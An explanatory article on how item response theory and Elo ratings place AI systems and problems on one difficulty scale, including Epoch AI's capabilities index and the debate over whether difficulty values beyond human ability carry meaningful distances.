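# Extending item response and Elo difficulty scales to problems no human can solve

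## How solvers and problems are placed on one scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that testing organisations use to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, as numbers on one scale. The difference between a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty determines the chance of a correct answer. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, works in much the same way, with an opponent in place of the question. Both methods use only the record of who succeeded at what, not what a question asks or how a game was played.

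For most of their history, these methods were applied to human solvers. AI systems now take many of the same tests, and once they solve a problem that no person has solved, the same calculation will produce a difficulty for it. Researchers disagree about what that number means, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the number is calculated.

### The response matrix

The data form a table called the response matrix, with a row for each solver (a person or an AI system) and a column for each item (any problem scored as solved or not solved). Each cell holds 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and is blank if the solver did not attempt the item. The matrix below is invented and far too small for real estimates, but it shows why the models are needed.

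| Solver | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | | 75 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | 25 |
| System X | | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| System Y | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75 |

A solver's percent correct depends on both the solver's ability and the difficulty of the items attempted. Ada has a higher percentage than System X, but her four items include item 1, which even Ben solved, while X's four include item 6, which neither system solved. On the two items they had in common, X solved both and Ada solved one. An item's success rate likewise depends on both its difficulty and the ability of the solvers who attempted it. Items 2 and 5 each have a success rate of one half, but two people attempted item 2 and two systems attempted item 5, and the systems solved every item they attempted that the people also attempted.

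Real matrices have the same gaps. *Data*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that grows over time. Its matrix covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, with 88.8% of the cells filled. Older models were tested on an earlier set of 713 or 880 problems and newer models on all of them, so most of the blanks are in the rows of weaker systems. On tests where an AI system works through a long task with tools, a row usually represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it those tools, so part of the "ability" in that row comes from the scaffold.

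### The one-parameter and two-parameter models

The simplest repair gives every solver one number and every item one number, and lets only the difference between them matter:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the solver's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It is also called the one-parameter model because each item has a single parameter. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes the construction of a physics test, presents the two as mathematically equivalent and attributes the separate names to a difference in attitude. Followers of Rasch start with the properties any measurement should have and build a test to meet them, while users of item response theory in general start with the data and look for a model that fits.

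The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and in this model they equal $e^{\theta - b}$. The natural logarithm of the odds is therefore $\theta - b$, which is why the scale's unit is called the logit, short for log-odds. A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and the chances on either side of that point are as follows.

| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Odds of success | Chance of success |
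|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
| −5 | 1 to 148 | 0.7% |
| −10 | 1 to 22,000 | 0.005% |

The logistic curve behind these figures is S-shaped, steep in the middle and very flat at both ends. A solver that makes 100 independent attempts at items 5 logits above its ability will fail all of them about half the time. If the items are 10 logits above its ability, it will fail all 100 in 99.5% of cases. A long run of failures is therefore good evidence that the gap is large, but it gives little indication of how large. Telling a gap of 10 logits from one of 12 by direct trial would take tens of thousands of attempts.

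Because the model subtracts difficulty from ability, an item's difficulty cancels when we compare two solvers' odds of success on it. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* shows that dividing the first solver's odds by the second's gives $e^{\theta_1 - \theta_2}$, which depends only on their abilities. Ada and System X can therefore be compared without sitting the same exam, provided that the model holds and a chain of common items or common solvers connects them. The model also assumes that, given ability and difficulty, a result on one item carries no further information about a result on another. Two questions about the same reading passage can violate that assumption.

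Items differ in more than difficulty. On some, a small gain in ability turns near-certain failure into near-certain success, while others respond sluggishly. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$ to each item to capture this:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

With $a = 2$, a solver one logit above the item succeeds 88% of the time; with $a = 0.5$, the same advantage gives only 62%. When two items differ in $a$, their response curves must cross, so which item is easier depends on the solver's ability. Suppose item A has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, and item B has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5. A solver of ability 0 succeeds on A 12% of the time and on B 50% of the time. A solver of ability 3 succeeds on A 98% of the time and on B 82%, so the item with the higher difficulty value is easier for the stronger solver. This cannot happen in the Rasch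 model, because all its curves have the same shape and differ only in position.

Models for multiple-choice tests often include a third parameter, which sets a minimum probability of a correct answer. This minimum is about 25% for a question with four options, because a solver who knows nothing can still guess.

### Estimating both sides at once

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so both have to be estimated from the same table of results. The standard method is maximum likelihood. *Estimation methods*, from the documentation for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, describes how it works. The program starts with trial values for all the abilities and difficulties and computes the probability that the model assigns to the result in each filled cell. It multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole table, then adjusts the values to make that likelihood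 as high as possible.

The most direct version alternates between estimating solvers' abilities and items' difficulties. In *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a tutorial written with the coding agent Claude Code, Briggs starts with every item at the same difficulty and finds the ability that best fits each solver's results. He then holds those abilities fixed, finds the best difficulty for each item, and repeats. On a classic dataset of 1,000 people answering five questions from a law school admission test, the estimates stopped changing after five rounds. The question that 92.4% of people answered correctly ended at −2.48 logits, and the one that 55.3% answered correctly ended at 0.62. Once the estimates settle, the model's predicted number of correct answers for each item matches the observed number.

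The method has two known faults. First, it stretches the scale by a factor of n/(n−1) for a test of n items, so Briggs's difficulties are about a quarter too spread out. On a 30-item test, the stretch would be about 3%. Second, no finite ability maximises the likelihood for people who answered all or none of the items correctly, because a more extreme value always fits slightly better. Of the 1,000 people, Briggs assigned an ability of 4 to the 298 who answered everything correctly and −4 to the 3 who answered nothing correctly. Likewise, no finite difficulty maximises the likelihood for an item that no solver has solved.

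Other methods make an assumption about the solvers. Marginal maximum likelihood, the subject of Briggs's *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*, averages over an assumed distribution of abilities instead of estimating each ability along with the items. A Bayesian analysis goes further and places a prior, a distribution assumed before seeing the data, on the abilities, the difficulties or both. Its estimates are a compromise between the prior and the data. The prior hardly matters when an item has plenty of successes and failures, but it can largely determine the estimate when there are very few.

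When data fit the Rasch model, blank cells in the table make the estimates less precise but do not bias them, according to Winsteps. The model no longer holds if newer systems are better at newer kinds of problem in a way that one ability number cannot express, and the blanks in a table like LiveCodeBench's could then distort the estimates.

### What the data leave open

The location of zero on the scale is arbitrary. If an analyst adds 50 to every ability and every difficulty, a solver at 1.3 facing an item at 0.3 moves to 51.3 and the item to 50.3. The gap is still 1 and the chance of success is still 73%. Every other prediction stays the same too, so no data could be evidence for one version over the other.

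The size of the unit is also arbitrary. In the two-parameter model, multiplying all abilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all discriminations by 10 leaves every probability unchanged. The Rasch model fixes the unit as the logit by setting every item's discrimination to 1.

An anchor is a convention that fixes the scale's zero, its unit, or both. Briggs sets zero at the average ability of the solvers, excluding those with perfect or zero scores. Analysts who use the two-parameter model often assume that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which fixes both the zero and the unit. Analysts can also hold a few well-studied items at values from an earlier analysis and estimate everything else relative to them.

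The choice of anchor affects what a reported number means but not the model's predictions. If zero is defined as the average solver's ability, adding ten strong AI systems to the sample raises that average and lowers every item's difficulty by the same amount, even though the items are unchanged. Anchoring the scale to a fixed set of items avoids this. An anchor also applies only to solvers and items that are connected through shared results. If people attempt one set of items and AI systems attempt another, with no item or solver in common, each group has its own arbitrary zero, and the results alone cannot determine how the two scales align.

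### Elo ratings and problems as opponents

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess organiser, developed his system for the United States Chess Federation from 1959 onwards, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes it as a numerical system in which rating differences convert into winning probabilities and back again. In its current form, the expected score of player A against player B, with a draw counting as half a win, is

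$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Elo's formula is the Rasch curve in other units. Since $10 = e^{2.303}$, the term $10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$ equals $e^{(R_A - R_B)/173.7}$. Dividing all ratings by 173.7 therefore turns Elo's formula into Rasch's, with the opponent's strength replacing the item's difficulty. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) contains the same substitution. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10. One logit is about 174 points, which is the figure Berg gives for the scale of the curve in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. Two logits are about 347 points, 5 logits about 870, and 10 logits about 1,740.

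The divisor of 400 is a somewhat arbitrary convention inherited from chess. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course materials, the chess federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and a divisor of 400 gives a player with a 200-point lead an expected score of about 76%, close to three-quarters. The logistic curve is also partly a convenience. Pelanek (2016), in *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems*, points out that the cumulative normal curve has a very similar shape and that the choice makes little difference in practice. This holds in the middle of the range, but the two curves diverge in the far tails.

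Pelanek, who writes mainly about Elo ratings in teaching software, treats a student's answer as a match against the item, which the student wins by answering correctly and loses by answering wrongly. After each match, both ratings move in opposite directions by a constant K times the difference between the result and the expected result. For example, a solver rated 1500 who attempts a problem rated 1700 has an expected score of 0.24. With K at 40, the value the World Chess Federation uses for new players, a success raises the solver's rating by about 30 points to 1530 and lowers the problem's to 1670. A failure is more likely, so it moves each rating by only about 10 points. After many such matches, the problem has a rating on the same scale as the solvers.

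Item response theory and Elo use the same curve but estimate abilities and difficulties differently. Maximum likelihood fits the whole table of results at once and treats each ability as constant. Elo processes the results once, in order, and can track a solver who is improving. However, its ratings depend on the constant K. If K is small, the ratings take longer to reach accurate values, and if K is large, they fluctuate too much with the last few results.

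### Order and distance

What a reader can conclude from these numbers depends on the type of scale. Elo took his classification of scales from Stevens, who published it in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so items at 0, 3, 9 and 12 could be relabelled 1, 2, 3 and 100 without losing any information. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same amount everywhere, and only the zero and the unit can be changed. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30. If difficulty is an interval scale, the step from 0 to 3 logits equals the step from 9 to 12. Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which neither logits nor Elo points have, so a player rated 1600 is not twice as strong as one rated 800.

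Elo wrote that his system uses an interval scale, and that its main unit comes from statistical and probability theory because chess has no physical standard to measure against. Logits have the same formal claim to being an interval scale, because the only changes that preserve a fitted model's predictions are shifting and stretching the scale, which are also the only changes an interval scale allows. Whether a good fit is enough to establish an interval scale is disputed.

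### The human ceiling

On a scale that includes both people and AI systems, the human ceiling is the difficulty above which no human solver succeeds. The logistic curve does not set such a cutoff, because the probability of success never reaches zero. If the best people are at 4 logits, a thousand independent attempts by people at that level on items of difficulty 9 should produce about seven successes. At difficulty 14, one success would take about 22,000 attempts. Any ceiling found in practice therefore depends on how many people have tried, and on the time and tools they had.

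Humans can check some items above the ceiling even though they cannot solve them. Every person may be unable to split a very large number into its prime factors, but anyone with a calculator can multiply the proposed factors together. A proof in a formal language can also be checkable in this way, since a simple program can verify each step. Humans can neither solve nor check other items, such as an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that might be too long and strange for any referee to follow, or a plan whose merits might show only after a century.

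People can fill in a cell of the response matrix for a problem they cannot solve, as long as they can check the answer. The 1 or 0 is then as authoritative as it is for an easy item. Otherwise, the entry has to rest on something else, such as agreement among several AI systems, and a scoring mistake passes directly into the difficulty estimate.

A difficulty value above the human ceiling can be interpreted in three ways. On the first view, the scale continues unchanged, so if the model fits, an item at 12 logits is harder than one at 9 in the same sense, and by the same amount, as an item at 3 is harder than one at 0, whichever solvers supplied the results. On the second view, the values give an order of difficulty but no trustworthy distances. On the third view, difficulty belongs to the population of solvers whose results produced it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory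 and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence among the weaknesses of item response theory as a way of evaluating AI systems.

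## The view that a fitted scale reaches past human ability

People who hold this view argue that difficulty values above the human ceiling can be read in the ordinary way, because the Rasch equation uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, whether or not the solver is a person. If an AI system of ability 12 succeeds half the time on an item, that item has a difficulty of 12 logits, even if no person could solve it. They treat the human ceiling as a fact about people and not about the scale, so a logit means the same above the ceiling as below it, just as a centimetre is the same length above the high jump world record as below it.

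The comparison with height assumes part of what it is meant to prove. A tape measure can give a bar's height even if no one clears it, but a problem's difficulty can be estimated only from solvers' results. Supporters of the view therefore need some reason to think that results from different groups of solvers measure the same thing. They offer a practical reason, that tests can overlap, and a mathematical one, which Rasch called specific objectivity.

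### Chaining overlapping tests

Suppose a group of people attempts items A and B, and B comes out 3 logits harder than A. A is too easy to be informative for a group of AI systems, but they also attempt B and C, and C comes out 4 logits harder than B. Adding the two differences places C 7 logits above A, even if nobody in the first group could solve C or even understand it. Stronger systems can then attempt C and D, extending the scale as long as each new group shares some items with the one before.

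Errors build up along such a chain. Independent errors partly cancel, so nine steps with a standard error of 0.3 logits each have a combined standard error of 0.9 logits. Errors that always point the same way do not cancel. If B suits AI systems better than it suits people of the same overall ability, C and everything above it will be misplaced relative to A, and further testing higher up the chain will not reveal the error.

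### Specific objectivity

Rasch wanted a comparison between two items to come out the same whichever solvers supplied the results, and a comparison between two solvers to come out the same whichever items they attempted. His model has both properties. Just as an item's difficulty cancels in a comparison of two solvers, a solver's ability cancels when an analyst divides that solver's odds on one item by the odds on another:

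$$\frac{\text{odds on item 1}}{\text{odds on item 2}} = \frac{e^{\theta - b_1}}{e^{\theta - b_2}} = e^{b_2 - b_1}$$

For items at 9 and 12 logits, the ratio is $e^3$, or about 20, for a weak solver and a strong one alike.

| Solver's ability | Odds on the item at 9 | Odds on the item at 12 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 403 | 1 to 8,103 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 7.4 | 20 |

Under the Rasch model, an analyst can measure the gap in difficulty between two items without knowing anyone's ability. The analyst keeps only the cases where a solver succeeded on exactly one of the two. If the items are 3 logits apart, about 95% of those successes should be on the easier item, whatever the solver's ability, so counting them gives the difference in difficulty. In principle, people who solved one of the items by rare luck would give the same 3 logits as a group of AI systems. This is the strongest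 form of the claim that a step in difficulty above the human ceiling is the same kind of thing as a step below it.

A person at 3 logits would produce a usable case about once in 385 attempts at the pair, so collecting a hundred would take nearly 40,000 attempts. Analysts can check the property where the ranges of two groups overlap, but they have to assume it where the ranges are far apart.

The word "specific" also limits the claim to a stated class of solvers and items for which the model holds, and the algebra cannot show that AI systems and people belong to the same class. Rasch's guarantee requires items to have equal discrimination. A two-parameter model lets discrimination vary and can fit the data better, but the logarithm of the ratio becomes $a_1(\theta - b_1) - a_2(\theta - b_2)$, which still contains the solver's ability unless $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equal.

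### One scale for 38 benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the fullest attempt to build a long scale from AI results, makes this trade. It places 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The researchers work at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and at Google DeepMind, which funded the project. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Most stop being useful within a few years, or even months, because the best systems come close to full marks.

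No single benchmark covers the whole range of AI capability. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. o1 and o3 would both score too high on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, for their results to distinguish them. Comparing GPT-2 with o3 therefore requires a chain of benchmarks in which each has some tested systems in common with the next.

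The equation is

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, $C_m$ is the capability of system $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of an item and a percentage in place of a success or failure. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how widely the tasks within the benchmark vary in difficulty: the more they vary, the more gradually scores rise.

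The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI ran some of the evaluations itself with a consistent setup and took the rest from outside sources, where the scaffold often differs between systems. Ho and colleagues excluded any system with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because systems scored on several benchmarks are what link the benchmarks together. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates changed little, but more systems received implausibly high or low ones.

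The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then minimizes the sum of squared differences between predicted and reported scores, plus a penalty that grows with the square of the fitted values. The penalty works much like a prior, limiting the size of estimates that the scores do not determine.

Ho and colleagues anchored the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so one unit of capability is one logit on WinoGrande. The table below lists some of their estimates and the WinoGrande score the equation implies for each.

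| System | Capability | Implied WinoGrande score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 80% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 91% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% |

The difference between o1 and GPT-5 amounts to about two percentage points on WinoGrande, the benchmark that defines the unit. Nearly all the evidence for that difference comes from harder benchmarks, which the fit connects to WinoGrande through systems tested on both or through longer chains of overlapping benchmarks. Supporters of the view expect a scale to grow this way, so that its upper part can be far from the tests that fixed its zero and still share their unit.

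The project fits its scale without any human results, which shows that the method works without human solvers but not that the scale extends past human ability. Someone has usually solved a benchmark's tasks before it is published, or at least written the answers or tests used to check solutions, so most of the items are ones that some person could solve.

### How far the evidence supports the scale

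The fitting program is not given release dates or the computing power used in training. When Ho and colleagues plotted the results against release dates, the scores of the best systems available at each date rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Arbitrary numbers would not be expected to climb steadily, so the trend suggests that the scale captures something real about the systems. It supports the order of the systems better than the distances between them, because a scale that only ranked them correctly would also rise over time. A fit with two straight lines finds that progress was nearly twice as fast from April 2024.

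The trend does not depend on a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time removing a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Using other benchmarks instead of WinoGrande as the anchor also changed the estimates very little.

The choice of period matters more. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards because earlier results are sparse. Adding about 100 older scores lowers the rate to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The difference may be due partly to slower progress before 2023 and partly to the limited data linking the older systems to the rest.

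Time horizons provide support from outside the benchmarks. A system's time horizon, as estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the systems with published horizons to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the others to test it. The line had an R-squared of 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The same exercise gave a median R-squared of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten systems, and high values are easy to get from so few points.

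On the fitted line, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, which corresponds to a doubling roughly every four months. This makes the scale's units easier to picture. The 0.85 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because both quantities rise as systems get newer, and any two measures that rise over the same years will correlate. Measuring a time horizon also requires a person who has completed the task or can estimate how long it would take, so time horizons cannot be used to test the scale on tasks that no person can do.

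The extrapolation is disputed even for tasks within human ability. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons projected from capability scores greatly overstate the length of research task that AI systems can complete in real work. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that the gap between projected and actual task lengths is growing. If he is right, the scale could still order benchmarks correctly, but the distances between scores would be a poor guide to practical ability.

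A further check by Ho and colleagues comes close to a test of specific objectivity. To see whether AI companies tune their systems to the benchmarks they advertise, they estimated capabilities from two sets of benchmarks created in 2024 or later. A major AI company had reported results on each of the nine benchmarks in the first set, and none had on the ten in the second. Capabilities came out 0.12 units higher on the first set, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. On average, then, the choice of set made little difference to the estimates. However, some systems could have gained on one set while others lost, with the differences cancelling out in the average, and nineteen benchmarks are too few to detect a small effect.

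An analyst could also run the same test in the other direction, estimating the benchmarks' difficulties from weak systems and again from strong ones, or separately from two companies' systems, and comparing the results. Ho and colleagues report no such comparison. This test matters more for problems beyond human ability than any check they did run, because the claim at issue is that an item's difficulty does not depend on who attempted it.

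The relative difficulty of two benchmarks sometimes seems to depend on which systems took them. The equation predicts scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, with an average R-squared of 0.81 for those with more than 40 scores. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well a system recognises places in images, Gemini systems beat their predictions while several Claude systems fell short. If only Claude systems had taken both benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified would have been rated easier relative to GeoBench than if only Gemini systems had. Ho and colleagues treat this as modest specialisation around a general ability, and a separate analysis of nearly the same data finds a second component in the scores.

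### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index uses a more convenient range, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

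Epoch AI's description of the index clearly states the view that the scale continues unchanged. It says that the scale is linear and has no maximum score, and that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the paper's fit puts the first at about 0.6 units and the second at about 1. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that advance less noticeable, and also warn that the estimate for GPT-3 is based on little data.

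The method has changed since the paper and now uses a Bayesian fit. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets readers compare systems directly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the new version, which uses the same equation but gives each capability and difficulty a flat prior from −50 to 50 on a raw scale and produces a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. The model estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and assumes less scatter when a predicted score is near 0% or 100%. The raw scale is then stretched and shifted so that the two reference systems score 130 and 150.

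Those two systems define the scale, so they have no uncertainty of their own, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. In an Epoch AI table that runs to the summer of 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6 with a 90% interval 2.3 points wide, and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 with an interval 5.8 points wide. An early StableLM model, far below the reference systems, scores 54.3 with an interval 39 points wide. The intervals widen with distance from the reference systems, as expected from a chain of comparisons, although the amount of data also differs between these models.

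A benchmark's difficulty and slope determine how an index score converts to a predicted score on that benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| Index score | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
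| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a system at 140 but easier for a system at 150, because the two benchmarks' curves have different slopes and cross. A 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML.

Real scores also scatter around the predictions. The data Epoch AI published for an earlier edition of the index include individual results on three mathematics benchmarks of very different difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of a competition exam), and FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3. A dash marks a result missing from the data.

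| System | Index score | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 139 | – | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

The progression is orderly, but in the same data two systems with almost the same index score as o3-mini, about 138.6, differed widely on OTIS Mock AIME. Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning scored 40%, and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%. Epoch AI warns that individual systems can fall outside its published intervals, which cover the average score expected at a given index value. A capability score therefore predicts the typical performance of systems at that level much better than it predicts the performance of any one system.

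Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the model to new data. o3 scored about 144 in that earlier edition and 147 in the later table. Comparisons between systems should use scores from a single edition, because 3 points equals more than two months of progress at the frontier.

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this ability advanced by 6 points a year. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this score as above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points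 above GPT-5, a larger lead than GPT-5 has over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Lee also reports scores by field. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A mathematics score of 170 means that Astra performs on mathematics benchmarks as a system with a general score of 170 would. The 6-point difference between Astra's two scores equals about five months of frontier progress, and the order of the two leading systems depends on the benchmarks included. The difficulty value for a very hard mathematics problem would also depend on whether the program used Astra's general score or its mathematics score.

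The top of the index can rise only while suitable benchmarks exist. Under the current rules, a system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts the benchmarks on a common footing, because scores near either end reveal little about capability. Someone therefore has to keep producing tasks that the best systems sometimes fail and sometimes solve, and has to be able to score the results. The equation sets no upper limit on the scale, but the supply of tasks that people can write and check may set one. (The difficulties of the newest benchmarks are also probably too high, since few systems have done well on them.)

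### A benchmark's difficulty and an item's difficulty

Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks don't have results available for individual questions. This let them include far more tests over a far wider range of difficulty, but the numbers describe whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has about 16,000 questions but enters the fit as one percentage per system. A benchmark with a few dozen questions is treated the same way.

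The results therefore depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. If an analyst splits a benchmark into two random halves of similar difficulty, each system has two nearly identical scores instead of one, and the fit counts the squared error twice. This roughly doubles the benchmark's influence on all capabilities and difficulties without adding any new answers. The split would not affect an item-level model, because the response matrix would contain the same responses. The Bayesian version estimates noise separately for each benchmark but still treats every score as separate evidence, so it has the same problem.

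A benchmark's difficulty also doesn't determine how hard its individual items are, so people may solve many items on one benchmark and almost none on another of the same difficulty. Consider two invented benchmarks, each with 100 items that follow the Rasch model. In the first, every item is at 9 logits. In the second, 50 items are at 3 logits and 50 are at 15. A solver of ability 9 should score 50% on both, so both have a benchmark difficulty of 9. The solver has an even chance on every item in the first, but in the second it should solve nearly all the easier items and almost none of the harder ones. If the best people have an ability of 4, they should get less than 1% on the first benchmark and about 37% on the second, almost all of it from the easier items.

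A fit to many systems would give the second benchmark a much shallower slope, because the expected score at ability 11 is 88% on the first benchmark and 51% on the second. But a shallow slope can also mean that the items are close together in difficulty and success on each depends only weakly on ability, as when luck or careless errors affect the results. Average scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

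A benchmark's difficulty and slope predict the chance of success on an item drawn at random from the benchmark. This is useful for forecasting scores and supports claims such as "a system at this level should solve about a quarter of FrontierMath", but not claims about a particular FrontierMath problem. An analyst who gives every problem the benchmark's value treats the first and second invented benchmarks as the same.

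The loss of detail is greatest for the items that matter most here. As systems improve, scores on a benchmark might level off at 90% either because the remaining items are beyond every current solver or because their answer keys are wrong, a fault that Ho and colleagues acknowledge in several benchmarks. Results for individual items would at least show which ones nobody solves, so that people could check the answers. Ho and colleagues recommend collecting such data across many benchmarks and fitting the model to single questions. This would again allow Rasch's comparison between pairs of items, provided that the slopes are equal and that some solvers succeed on one item of a pair and fail on the other.

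## The view that the numbers give an order but not distances

People who hold this view accept that an item at 12 logits is harder than one at 9, but they deny that the results show the step from 9 to 12 is as large as the step from 0 to 3. Their argument is older than AI benchmarks and comes from measurement theory, which studies what must be true of people or objects for numbers to represent amounts of something.

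The Rasch scale can be relabeled so that the relative distances between items change but the predictions do not. Suppose an analyst replaces every ability $\theta$ with $e^{\theta}$ and every difficulty $b$ with $e^{b}$. The odds of success, $e^{\theta - b}$, are now the new ability divided by the new difficulty, so every prediction stays the same. But the items at 0, 3, 9 and 12 logits move to about 1, 20, 8,103 and 162,755, and the two steps of 3 logits become steps of about 19 and 155,000. The rule that only shifting and stretching preserve the predictions therefore holds only while the formula subtracts difficulty from ability, and anyone who wants to read distances off the scale needs a reason to prefer subtraction.

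### How an ordering can force distances

A scale of weight gives distances as well as an order because weights physically add. Two lumps of clay pressed into one weigh as much as the two did separately, so people can build a scale by counting copies of a unit. Abilities can't be combined this way, and researchers once took this to mean that mental tests could give only an order, as Perline, Wright and Wainer recall in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979).

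In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey published another route to an interval scale, called additive conjoint measurement. It starts from a ranking of solver-item pairs by their chance of success and gets distances from the trade-offs in that ranking. Suppose a weaker solver has the same chance on item 1 as a stronger solver has on item 2, and the same chance on item 2 as the stronger solver has on item 3. If the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, the steps in difficulty from item 1 to item 2 and from item 2 to item 3 are equal, because each matches the gap in ability between the two solvers. The analyst can repeat this with more items to mark off equal distances along the scale.

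This works only if the trade-offs are consistent whichever solvers and items the analyst picks. Single cancellation requires that a solver that does at least as well as another on one item does at least as well on all of them, and that an item at least as easy as another for one solver is at least as easy for every solver. Double cancellation requires trade-offs to add up consistently. The table below gives invented chances of success for three solvers on three items.

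| Solver | Easy item | Medium item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 73% | 38% | 12% |
| Middling | 88% | 62% | 27% |
| Strong | 95% | 82% | 50% |

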